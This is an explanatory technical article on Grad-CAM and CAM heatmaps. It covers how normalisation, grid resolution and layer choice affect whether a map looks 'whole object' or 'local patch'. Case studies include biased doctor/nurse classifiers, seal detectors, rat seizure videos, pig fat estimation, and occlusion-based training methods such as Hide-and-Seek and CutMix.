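# Using Grad-CAM heatmaps to judge whether an image classifier uses whole objects or local patches

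## How a class activation map is made and what people read from it

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a coarse heatmap over an image to show which regions supported an image classifier's answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Both techniques apply to convolutional neural networks, which became the dominant type of program for image recognition in the 2010s.

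Making a Grad-CAM heatmap takes little computation: one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Researchers use the maps to catch classifiers that rely on the wrong thing, such as one that told nurses from doctors by face and hairstyle. They also use them to judge whether a network recognises a cat as a whole animal or from a local patch. A local patch is a small region, such as an ear or a piece of fur, that one can recognise without the rest of the cat. If the colour spreads over the entire cat, people tend to conclude that the network represents the whole animal. If there is one hot spot on the ear, they conclude that it relies on the ear. Whether either conclusion follows depends on how the map is made, because several of the steps affect how far the colour spreads.

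### What the network computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through layers of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often 3 positions wide and 3 high. Each filter slides over the grid, and at every stop the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums, one for each location, form a new grid called a feature map, with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer slide over these feature maps, so patterns of edges can combine into patterns for eyes or wheels. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network labels most of its example photographs correctly.

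Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, which shrinks the grid. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, a photograph 224 pixels on a side ends up as 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The end of the network condenses these into one number per class ("hen", "barbell", "tiger cat"), called the class score or logit. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. CAM and Grad-CAM explain the raw score, before the softmax is applied. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a worked example for the Keras programming library, turns the softmax off before computing the heatmap.

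One cell of a late feature map depends on far more of the photograph than a single filter's width, since every layer extends the reach of the layer below. The part of the input image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ wide and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time:

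$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

With two layers of 3-wide filters that move one pixel at a time, each output value depends on a region 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. If the lower layer's filters move two pixels at a time, the upper layer adds 4 pixels instead of 2, making the region 7 pixels wide. Over many layers, the width grows to 212 pixels for VGG-16, an older network, and 483 for ResNet-50. So on a 224-pixel photograph, each of ResNet-50's 49 final cells can in principle respond to the entire image.

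In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the cell's value much more than pixels near the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence as the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel, and finds that it falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. Central pixels have more influence because more routes through the network connect them to the cell. In one dimension, with filters 2 wide and all weights equal to one, the number of routes from each pixel follows the binomial coefficients, so ten layers give 252 routes from the central pixel and one from each edge. The region with non-negligible influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion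 to the number of layers. The proofs cover simplified networks, though, and Luo and colleagues also observed that the effective field widens during training. The architecture therefore sets only an upper limit on how much of the photograph a trained cell uses, and the actual amount has to be measured.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network replaces each feature map by its mean, a step called global average pooling, and one linear layer then adds up the means using a separate set of weights for each class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant, the bias. The class score is

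$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

This contains nothing but sums, so one can swap their order, combining the feature maps at each location first and averaging over locations last:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Apart from the factor $Z$, each cell holds its location's contribution to the score, so the map is an exact breakdown, not an estimate. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy, and they write a sum where the formula above has a mean. In their examples, the maps for "hen" and for "briard", a breed of dog, highlight the animal's head. For a single photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the rounded top, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

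Plenty of networks end differently. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers between its last feature maps and its scores, and Zhou and colleagues had to cut those out and retrain before they could draw a CAM, at a cost of about two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM gets around this by using gradients where CAM uses the classifier's weights. The gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score would rise if that one cell rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, delivers all these gradients in one go. Their average over a feature map serves as the weight of that feature map:

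$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Negative cells count against the class, and Selvaraju and colleagues expected them to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. Removing them makes it much easier to locate the object. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the localisation error (the share of images with a wrong label or a badly placed box) was 59.65% with the negative cells removed and 74.98% with them left in.

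To display the map, software enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells. It then converts the numbers to colours, from blue (low) to red (high), and lays the result over the photograph as a transparent layer.

For a network that does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods agree. Differentiating the score formula gives

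$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

for every cell of feature map $k$. Since the gradients within a feature map are all equal, their average is the same number, so $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$ and

$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{M_c(i,j)}{Z}$$

Grad-CAM at the last layer is thus CAM divided by a constant, with the negatives removed. Before that removal, its cells add up to exactly $S_c - b_c$. (The main text of *Grad-CAM* gives the two sets of weights as equal. Its appendix has the constant, which vanishes anyway once the software rescales the map for display.)

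With most other final layers, the cells of the map need not add up to the class score. When there are further layers above the feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging it discards those differences. HiResCAM, a later variant, drops the averaging for this reason. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network above the feature maps.

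### The same numbers, two pictures

For example, a classifier might produce two feature maps, each a grid of 2 by 2 cells. One responds strongly to an ear in the top left corner and has weight 0.5. The other responds weakly to fur everywhere and has weight 1.

$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

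If this is a pooled network with zero bias, the class score is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The corner with the ear contributes half of it, and the other three cells together contribute the rest.

Colour scales run from 0 to 1, so the software has to rescale these numbers somehow. The code by fchollet divides by the maximum:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the colour scale in that code, one third is a sky blue, clearly distinct from the dark navy of zero. The entire square lights up, with a red corner. Other software subtracts the minimum first, so that the values stretch all the way from 0 to 1:

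$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now one cell is red and three are navy. MONAI, a medical imaging library, has shipped with this kind of stretch as its default, but with the scale reversed so that the largest value becomes 0.

Suppose the animal fills the square. Coverage is the share of the object's area that the heatmap marks above a chosen threshold. Zhou and colleagues drew their boxes around everything above 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. At either threshold, dividing the map by its maximum gives 100% coverage, while stretching it from minimum to maximum gives 25%. A reader would call the first picture "whole object" and the second "patch", although the network, photograph and class score are the same in both, and the second picture hides half of the evidence.

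The min–max stretch can widen a map rather than narrow it when the software keeps negative cells, as is often done with plain CAM. Suppose the cells are 3, 0, 0 and −3. The two zeros contribute nothing to the class. Dividing by the maximum leaves them at zero, but the min–max stretch lifts them to 0.5, well above both thresholds, so three cells are marked instead of one. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found this effect in real photographs. Some maps contain a spot with an exceptionally low value, and the stretch then raises everything else so much that nearly the whole image counts as object.

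Kim and colleagues also measured the average effect of the rescaling method. They used CAM to draw boxes around birds, with three different networks, and scored the boxes at three levels of required overlap with the true box. The mean score was 61.13 with the min–max stretch, 62.37 with division by the maximum, and 64.29 with their own method, which subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum. They picked the best threshold separately for each method, so the differences come from the rescaling. A gap of one to three points is modest for an average over thousands of pictures, but the few affected images can change completely, which is a problem for someone who judges a network by a handful of pictures in a figure.

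Both kinds of rescaling also discard the map's absolute values. A peak of 30 and a peak of 0.3 come out equally red, so the colours don't show how much evidence there was in total.

### Cell size and the choice of layer

With a 224-pixel photograph and a 7 by 7 map, each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. A bird 60 pixels across spans about two cells in each direction, so the map cannot precisely mark its head and leave out its tail. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph also spreads the hot areas. If a single cell is hot, all others are zero and the software interpolates linearly, the hot area at a 20% threshold is about 51 pixels across at its widest. A round object up to 50 pixels across, centred on that cell, is fully covered even though only one cell is hot. Coverage indicates how widely the evidence is spread only when the object is several cells wide. An animal 200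 pixels across spans six or seven cells each way, and dozens of cells must have positive values to colour all of it.

Zhou and colleagues removed the upper layers of GoogLeNet, another standard network, to get maps of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The localisation error, allowing five guesses at the label, fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the altered network was slightly worse at naming the objects. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but they also added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. Even a 14 by 14 grid may be too coarse for some objects. Selvaraju and colleagues report a photograph in which Grad-CAM failed to pick out bicycles, and they suspect that the frames were too thin for the grid.

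Drawing the map from an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, and Grad-CAM allows this for any convolutional layer, but the result is usually worse. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved to earlier layers in VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at locating the cat. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, except where the grid changes size, and in the early part of the network the maps did not locate the animal at all. Cells in early layers have small receptive fields, and their feature maps respond to edges and textures that can occur anywhere in a photograph. Grad-CAM gives each feature map only one weight, so it treats an edge on the cat the same as an identical edge on the sofa behind it. Grad-CAM also no longer equals CAM at these layers, so the cells are not guaranteed to add up to the score. Because differences in layer, grid size or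 rescaling may change the width of a heatmap regardless of what the network learned, a comparison of two networks by heatmap width should use comparable layers, the same grid size and the same rescaling.

### Three claims about a wide map

Suppose all of that is in order, and the map still covers the whole cat. People rest three different claims on such a picture:

- **Location:** the evidence for the answer lies in these regions.
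- **Joint use:** the network needs several of the parts together, and one alone won't do.
- **Arrangement:** it matters how the parts lie relative to one another.

Grad-CAM was designed to locate the parts of an image that matter to a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it by masking patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how far the class score changed. The patches that changed the score most tended to be the ones Grad-CAM marked, with a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM (1 would be perfect agreement). The maps therefore had some faithfulness, which is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network's output depends on, but the agreement was loose.

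A heatmap can be hard to interpret even when it marks the correct location. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a small network that learned to tell cats from cars after someone had added a white square to the corner of every car picture. The Grad-CAM map peaked inside the square on every test picture that had one, and in the same corner on 92% of the pictures that didn't. The absence of the square may well have decided the network's answer on those pictures, even though the heatmap would look broken to someone judging it by eye.

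The difficulty is more basic when the question is whether a network uses parts jointly or relies on their arrangement. In a toy example, a grid has two cells, left and right. An "ear" feature map holds the values 1 and 0, and a "paw" feature map holds 0 and 1, so there is an ear on the left and a paw on the right. Three networks compute the class score from these maps by different rules. The first adds the ear total to the paw total. The second multiplies the two totals. The third multiplies the ear value in the left cell by the paw value in the right cell and ignores the other values.

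Under the adding rule, every gradient is 1, so both weights are 1 and the map is (1, 1). Under multiplication of totals, the gradient for any ear cell equals the paw total, and the gradient for any paw cell equals the ear total. Both totals are 1, so the map is again (1, 1). Under the positional rule, only one cell in each feature map has a gradient of 1, so the weights are one half and the map is (0.5, 0.5). Dividing by the maximum gives (1, 1).

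| Rule for the class score | Heatmap | Score, intact | Score, paw removed | Score, ear and paw swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ears + paws | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ears × paws | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ear on the left × paw on the right | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmaps are identical and cover everything. Removing the paw identifies the adding rule, because half the score remains. Swapping the parts distinguishes the two multiplying rules. A holistic, or configural, representation depends on how the parts are arranged, not only on which parts are present. Only the positional rule meets that definition, and its heatmap is no wider than the others.

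After its last feature maps, a pooled network only adds, so any joint use of parts or dependence on their layout has to happen earlier, within the receptive fields of individual cells. In ResNet-50, these fields are in theory easily large enough for that, at 483 pixels across. But CAM shows only each cell's final contribution, not the computation that produced it.

Average pooling also gives a reason to expect wide maps from networks that simply add up parts. Zhou and colleagues argue that it pushes a network to detect the full extent of an object, because each additional part detected raises the mean, whereas max pooling counts only the strongest cell. Their results fit this argument. GoogLeNet's localisation error was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling, while classification performance was about equal. The argument depends only on detecting all the parts, so it would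 apply equally if they were in the wrong places.

A small hot spot also doesn't prove that the network used only a local patch. Since one cell can respond to most of the photograph, a single cell could in principle combine evidence from the whole animal, and the heatmap would then show a spot 32 pixels wide. The bell-shaped influence that Luo and colleagues found makes this less likely for a typical cell, but still possible.

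## Checking whether a network looks at the subject at all: medical staff, wildlife, rats and pigs

To answer some questions about a network, we only need the first of the three claims, the one about location. A network that recognizes seals by the ice around them, or tells doctors from nurses by their hair, is using evidence from the wrong place. A coarse map can reveal this without showing how parts combine. Grad-CAM's best-known success is an example of this use.

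### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the same search engine but got only 82% right at test time. Its heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

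The team then added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained. The new network got 90% right on a more balanced test set. For two doctors whom the first network had labelled nurses, the heatmaps now highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope. Both networks correctly labelled a third person as a nurse, but the first network's heatmap highlighted her face and the second's highlighted her short sleeves, so checking only the label on that photograph would not have revealed the first network's problem.

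The first heatmaps alone could not show that the network relied on gender. A hot spot on a face is consistent with a network that responds to gender, but also with one that responds to glasses, age or surgical caps. Grad-CAM shows where the network responds, and a person has to guess which feature there matters. The errors narrow the possibilities, because glasses would not explain why the network mislabeled female doctors and male nurses in particular. The team then tested the guess by retraining the network with a different gender ratio, and accuracy rose. If the network had been responding to surgical caps, there would have been no obvious reason for the new ratio to help.

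The new photographs added new faces, backgrounds, poses and clothes as well as changing the gender ratio, and more varied training data tends to help any classifier, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the ratio. A third network, retrained on equally new photographs with the old gender ratio, would have separated the two effects.

The first network seems to have used more than the face. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would get 85.5% of the original training photographs right (the mean of 78% and 93%), but only 50% on a test set with equally many men and women in each profession. The first network scored 82%, so it must have used other cues unless its test set was nearly as lopsided as the training set. The heatmaps helped find the cue that caused the problem but showed much less about what else the network had learned.

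### Agreement with occlusion, and with people

Occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph with a blank square, was used to test how far the maps can be trusted to find the right place. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Grad-CAM's rank correlation on this test was 0.254, higher than that of two other techniques of the time. c-MWP, which passes a kind of relevance signal back through the network, scored 0.220, and Guided Backpropagation, which draws a pixel-level picture from modified gradients, scored 0.168. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation picture, reached 0.261.

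Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion more than the other methods did, but the agreement was still weak. Squaring the rank correlation of 0.254 gives about 0.06, so Grad-CAM's ranking of patches accounts for roughly 6% of the variance in occlusion's ranking. Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself, since photographs rarely contain blank squares.

Grad-CAM looks better in the "pointing game", which checks whether the hottest point of the map lies on an object of the named category. In the team's version, a method also scores when its map stays below a threshold for a category that isn't in the picture. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. But the game tests whether the map finds the object, which may have played no part in the network's answer. In another experiment, the team imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above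 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still landed on the dog and the cat. The team reasonably presents this as robustness, but it also means that a map for one class shows where the evidence for that class lies, whatever the network answers.

Two further tests measured whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could use the visualisations. In the first, 43 workers saw a visualisation for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and had to say which kind it showed. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone, while random guessing would give 50%.

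In the second, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, which is less accurate (a mean average precision of 69.20 against 79.09). They saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. They favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone. People could therefore pick the better network from the pictures, but most of their preference was already present without Grad-CAM. The result is also weak evidence for a general rule, because it covers only one pair of networks and VGG-16's pictures may look better for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

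Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, distinguish whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person (plausibility) from whether it reflects what the network used (faithfulness). The trust test is mostly about plausibility. A biologist would find a heatmap on the outline of a whale plausible whether or not the network used the outline, so Bent and colleagues advise ecologists to alter the images as well as inspect the heatmaps.

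### Seals on ice

Members of the same group had done this for a seal detector. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw boxes around harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. (Jiayi Zhou of Duke University is not the Zhou who introduced CAM.) The researchers worried that the detector might respond to the surroundings instead of the animal.

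They used two relatives of Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM. Both skip Grad-CAM's averaging and multiply each cell of a feature map by its own gradient. LayerCAM throws out negative gradients before it adds up the feature maps. HiResCAM adds everything first and throws out negative totals at the end, so evidence against a seal can cancel evidence for one. A third method, LIME, blanks out patches in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the detector's responses. On 76 test images with 132 boxes drawn by people, the results were:

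| Method | Highlighted pixels that lie inside a box | Boxes hit by the hottest pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.69% | 125 of 132 |
| HiResCAM | 58.56% | 92 of 132 |
| LIME | 48.76% | 122 of 132 |

The maps mostly highlight seals. Between a third and a half of the highlighted pixels fall outside the boxes, but some of this is unavoidable because the seals are small in these photographs and the grid is coarse. The gap between the first two rows is harder to dismiss. Both use the same detector, layer and photographs, but the hit rate is 95% or 70% depending on how the formula treats gradients that count against a seal.

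The perturbation tests are firmer evidence. Zhou and colleagues divided each image into small patches of similar colour and selected those that overlapped the detected seal. They altered whichever patch lowered the detector's confidence most, then the next, until the confidence fell below 0.5 or they had made 80 attempts. Filling the patches with a flat background colour suppressed 97.33% of detections, and random noise suppressed 80.00%. Blurring suppressed only 21.33% and lowered confidence by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the flat fill.

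Zhou and colleagues present this as a check on whether the heatmaps are faithful. However, the procedure selects patches using the detector's box and trial and error, without using the heatmaps. It shows only that the detector needs the pixels where the seal is.

They also conclude that the detector relies on "intact body contours". That is possible, but the flat fill removes the seal's contour, fur, shading and size all at once. The blur result suggests that the detector mostly doesn't need fine detail, but it could still be using either the outline or a smooth, dark, seal-sized blob. Darkness alone isn't enough, because filling patches with pure black also erased the detection in the 40 images where that edit succeeded. Still, most of the detector's false alarms involved dark shapes, including several patches of black ice. It classified one patch of ice as a seal with a confidence of 0.58,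 and both LayerCAM and HiResCAM highlighted the ice. Heatmaps for seals and for black ice are equally well centred on the object in the detector's box, so a person has to recognise the black ice to know that the detection is wrong.

A flat or noisy patch is also unlike anything in Glacier Bay, so the detector may have failed partly because the image looked strange. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, addressed this by using an image generator to paint realistic ice or water over the seals. They used a different detector, YOLOv9, and the 44 test images in which it had found seals with enough confidence. After the seals were painted over, 36 of the images (82%) had no detections left. They also pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds each, including offices and cityscapes, and only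 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%) lost their detection. The loss rate was highest on beaches, at 31.8%. These two results are better evidence than any of the heatmaps about whether the detector uses the animal or its surroundings.

Their third edit replaced the seals with boats. The generator produced a convincing boat in 20 images, and the detector labelled 10 of these boats as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suspect that it confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. The generator also had to fit each boat into a seal-shaped hole, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a detector can rely on the right region and still misidentify the object in it.

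### Rats and the question of movement

Das, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Seizures*, trained networks to recognise epileptic seizures in rats, using 24,131 video clips of 20 animals filmed from above in their cages. Their main video network scored 0.968 out of 1 on macro-F1, which combines missed seizures and false alarms and averages over the classes. They used Grad-CAM to check whether it had learned a shortcut. The heat was concentrated on the rat's body in a clip of a severe seizure and diffuse in a clip without a seizure. They write that the maps "strongly suggest" that the network uses the animal's movements and has not memorised the cage background.

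The maps support the second half of that sentence better than the first. A network that recognised the rat's posture in a single frame, or responded to its fur, would also put the heat on the rat. Detecting movement requires comparing frames, and a hot spot on the body doesn't show whether the network does that. Das and colleagues also found that a network given one frame per clip scored only 0.569, while one given 16 frames scored 0.970. The network therefore probably uses movement, though four frames already gave 0.940, and extra frames also provide more chances to catch a distinctive posture. Playing the frames in a random order would help to distinguish movement from posture. Das and colleagues mention this test, along with erasing the rat from the video and training on the empty cage, and they concede that ruling out shortcuts would take such stricter controls.

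Their best protection against background shortcuts was the dataset's design. They paired each seizure clip with a seizure-free clip of the same rat from the same recording session, so the network can't use the cage, camera angle or lighting to identify seizures. It might still use subtler differences, such as bedding that the rat has pushed around.

They also came across a shortcut that no heatmap could have located. In RodEpil, a public collection of rat videos, every clip without a seizure had 301 frames at 30 frames per second, and every clip with a seizure had 291 frames at 29. On the raw files their network scored a near-perfect 0.9996. After they converted all the videos to the same length and frame rate, it scored 0.979. A frame rate has no position in the picture. Grad-CAM would have had to put its colours somewhere all the same, and if they had fallen on the rat, the map would have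 looked reassuring. What gave the problem away was the suspiciously high score. (Another network, SlowFast, scored a perfect 1.000 even on the converted files, and Das and colleagues flag that result as suspect too.)

### Pigs, where an even map would be bad news

The rat study treated heat on the animal as a good sign. Bashar, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *What's Under the Skin?*, had a different concern and used nearly the opposite criterion. Their system, PigFormer, estimates the thickness of a pig's back fat and loin muscle from a depth camera on the ceiling. It first cuts out the pig and turns it into a height map, a grid in which each cell holds the height of the pig's back at that point and cells outside the pig are zero. A small network then reads the grid as 224 slices from tail to head. Bashar and colleagues wanted to know whether this network had learned something about anatomy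 or was just using crude overall statistics, such as average height or body volume. They argue that if it used only such statistics, a map of what it uses should be roughly uniform across the pig, so an uneven map would point to anatomy.

They did not use Grad-CAM. Their method builds on SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients. If $x$ is the height map, $f$ the network's estimate and $\varepsilon_k$ the noise in the $k$-th of 20 copies, the importance of each cell is

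$$A(x) = |x| \odot \frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \big| \nabla_x f(x + \varepsilon_k) \big|$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell. They add up the cells in each slice, divide by the largest total, and average the curves over 79 test cases. The result has a sharp peak at the rump and a broad plateau from the ribs to the shoulders. Bashar and colleagues conclude that this "rules out the global-statistic hypothesis".

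The uneven curve doesn't quite rule out a crude statistic, because the method would produce an uneven curve for one too. Suppose the network only computed the average height. Its gradient would then be the same in every cell of the pig, with or without noise. But the formula multiplies the gradient by the height, and the next step adds up the cells across the pig's width, so each slice would score in proportion to its cross-sectional area. A slice 40 cells wide and 0.8 metres high would get 32 units, and one 25 cells wide and 0.6 metres high would get 15. After division by the maximum, the curve would run from 1 down to 0.47, with peaks wherever the pig is tall and broad. The real curve may well be more uneven than that, but checking would require comparing it with the pig's cross-sections. The peaks fall on recognisable anatomy, but this is weak evidence because any peak would fall on some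 part of the pig. The last rib, where the team had measured fat and muscle by ultrasound, lies on the rising edge of the plateau and not at a peak.

As with the seals, the better evidence comes from a test that needs no heatmap. Bashar and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to four overall statistics: mean height, maximum height, volume and area. Its average error was 9.13 mm, hardly better than the 9.51 mm from always guessing the training average. PigFormer's was 3.91 mm, so it must be doing more than computing a weighted sum of those four statistics. A linear model with 15 measurements, including the mean heights of five zones along the spine, had an error of 6.16 mm. Arrangement may also matter, since PigFormer's error rose from 4.22 to 4.86 mm when the team mirrored some of the training inputs so that head and tail changed places.

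Heat spread evenly over an animal's body would be a success in the rat study, because the network would be using the animal and not the cage, but a failure in the pig study, because the network might be averaging over the body. The two standards are compatible because each team was trying to exclude a different alternative. Das and colleagues were comparing the animal with its background. In the pig study the background was already gone, and multiplying by the height kept it at zero in the maps, so only differences within the body could count.

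Someone might conclude that a network represents a whole cat because the heatmap covers the animal evenly. Like Bashar and colleagues' claim, this conclusion concerns what happens within the body. By Bashar and colleagues' standard, the even colouring would count against it, because the network might just be averaging fur.

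## Training networks to look beyond the most telling part: Hide-and-Seek and CutMix

Weakly supervised object localisation aims for a map that covers the whole object evenly, which would have been a bad sign in the pig study. Much of the habit of treating a small hot spot as a defect comes from this field. The task is to draw boxes around objects using a network trained only on labels such as "dog", because labels are far cheaper to collect than boxes. The standard method keeps the CAM cells above a threshold, finds the largest connected region and fits the tightest box around it. The overlap score is the area this box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover together. A score of at least 0.5 usually counts as a hit.

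A map that marks only the most telling part fails this test. If a dog's head takes up a fifth of the true box, even a perfect box around the head scores 0.2. *Online Refinement of Low-level Feature Based Activation Map* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2021) shows a bird on which CAM highlights only the head, and treats this as a limitation of CAM. But the network is trained to predict the correct label, so once the head is enough to identify a dog, responding to the tail as well reduces the training loss very little. The map may therefore show accurately where the network's evidence lies, even though it outlines the dog poorly.

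### Hiding parts of the photograph

In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018) tried to widen the heatmaps by changing the training photographs. Their program divides a 224-pixel photograph into a grid, for example 16 squares of 56 pixels each. It hides each square with a probability of 0.5 and draws a new selection every time the network trains on the photograph. A dog's face may be hidden in one round, and its legs and tail in another. At test time the network gets the full photograph, and the heatmap is an ordinary CAM.

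Hide-and-Seek fills the hidden squares with the average colour of the training set. Black squares would shift the filters' outputs away from their values on complete photographs. With the average colour, a filter's output on a hidden square equals its expected output on a visible one, so the later layers receive similar inputs on average in training and at test time.

Singh and colleagues gave the networks the correct label when measuring localisation, so better classification could not raise the score. AlexNet with average pooling located 54.90% of the objects in ImageNet photographs after ordinary training and 58.75% after training with hidden squares 32 pixels wide. GoogLeNet improved from 58.41% to 60.29%. Classification accuracy also rose, from 76.15% to 77.20% in their main ImageNet comparison. In their example pictures, the heatmaps extend from animals' faces to their bodies and cover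 the tails of a snake and a squirrel, which the ordinary network missed.

Hiding squares also removed the disadvantage of max pooling. Without hiding, AlexNet found 50.40% of objects with max pooling and 54.90% with average pooling. With hiding, it found 59.27% with max pooling and 58.43% with average pooling, so max pooling can also produce a wide map.

### Cutout and CutMix

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes Cutout, which blanks out one square at a random position in a training image. For CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, the square is 16 pixels wide. Letting the square extend past the edge of the image turned out to be critical for good performance, perhaps because the network needs to see some nearly complete photographs. Cutout lowered the error rate of an 18-layer ResNet from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR-10,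 and from 22.46% to 21.96% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

An early version of Cutout covered the regions that had activated the network most strongly in the previous round, often heads, legs or wheels. Covering random squares worked just as well, so DeVries and Taylor did that instead. This makes it less clear that the gain came from breaking the network's reliance on the most telling part, since more varied training pictures might have helped anyway.

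Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that blank squares waste training pixels. Their method fills the gap with the same region of another photograph and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the photographs, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for their labels, and $M$ for a mask that is 1 where the first photograph stays and 0 where the second replaces it, the new training example is

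$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and makes the patch $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the photograph. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the patch on a 224-pixel photograph is 112 pixels on a side, a quarter of the area. A Saint Bernard with such a patch of miniature poodle gets the label "75% Saint Bernard, 25% miniature poodle". (Where the patch hangs over the edge, the program corrects $\lambda$ to the true area.)

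Yun and colleagues illustrate this with CAMs for the two breeds. When Cutout blanks part of the photograph, the map for "Saint Bernard" highlights less telling parts such as the belly. On the CutMix picture, the two maps locate the two dogs correctly. Yun and colleagues present this as a check that CutMix "is indeed learning to recognize two objects" from partial views. However, all the maps come from a standard ResNet-50 trained with neither method. They show that an ordinary network can already use the belly when other evidence is missing, but they cannot show what training with CutMix adds.

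The evidence for that is in the scores of networks that did train with each method. These are the results for ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Training | Correct label, ImageNet | Correct label and box, ImageNet | Correct label and box, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Cutout | 77.1 | 46.7 | 52.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 47.3 | 54.8 |

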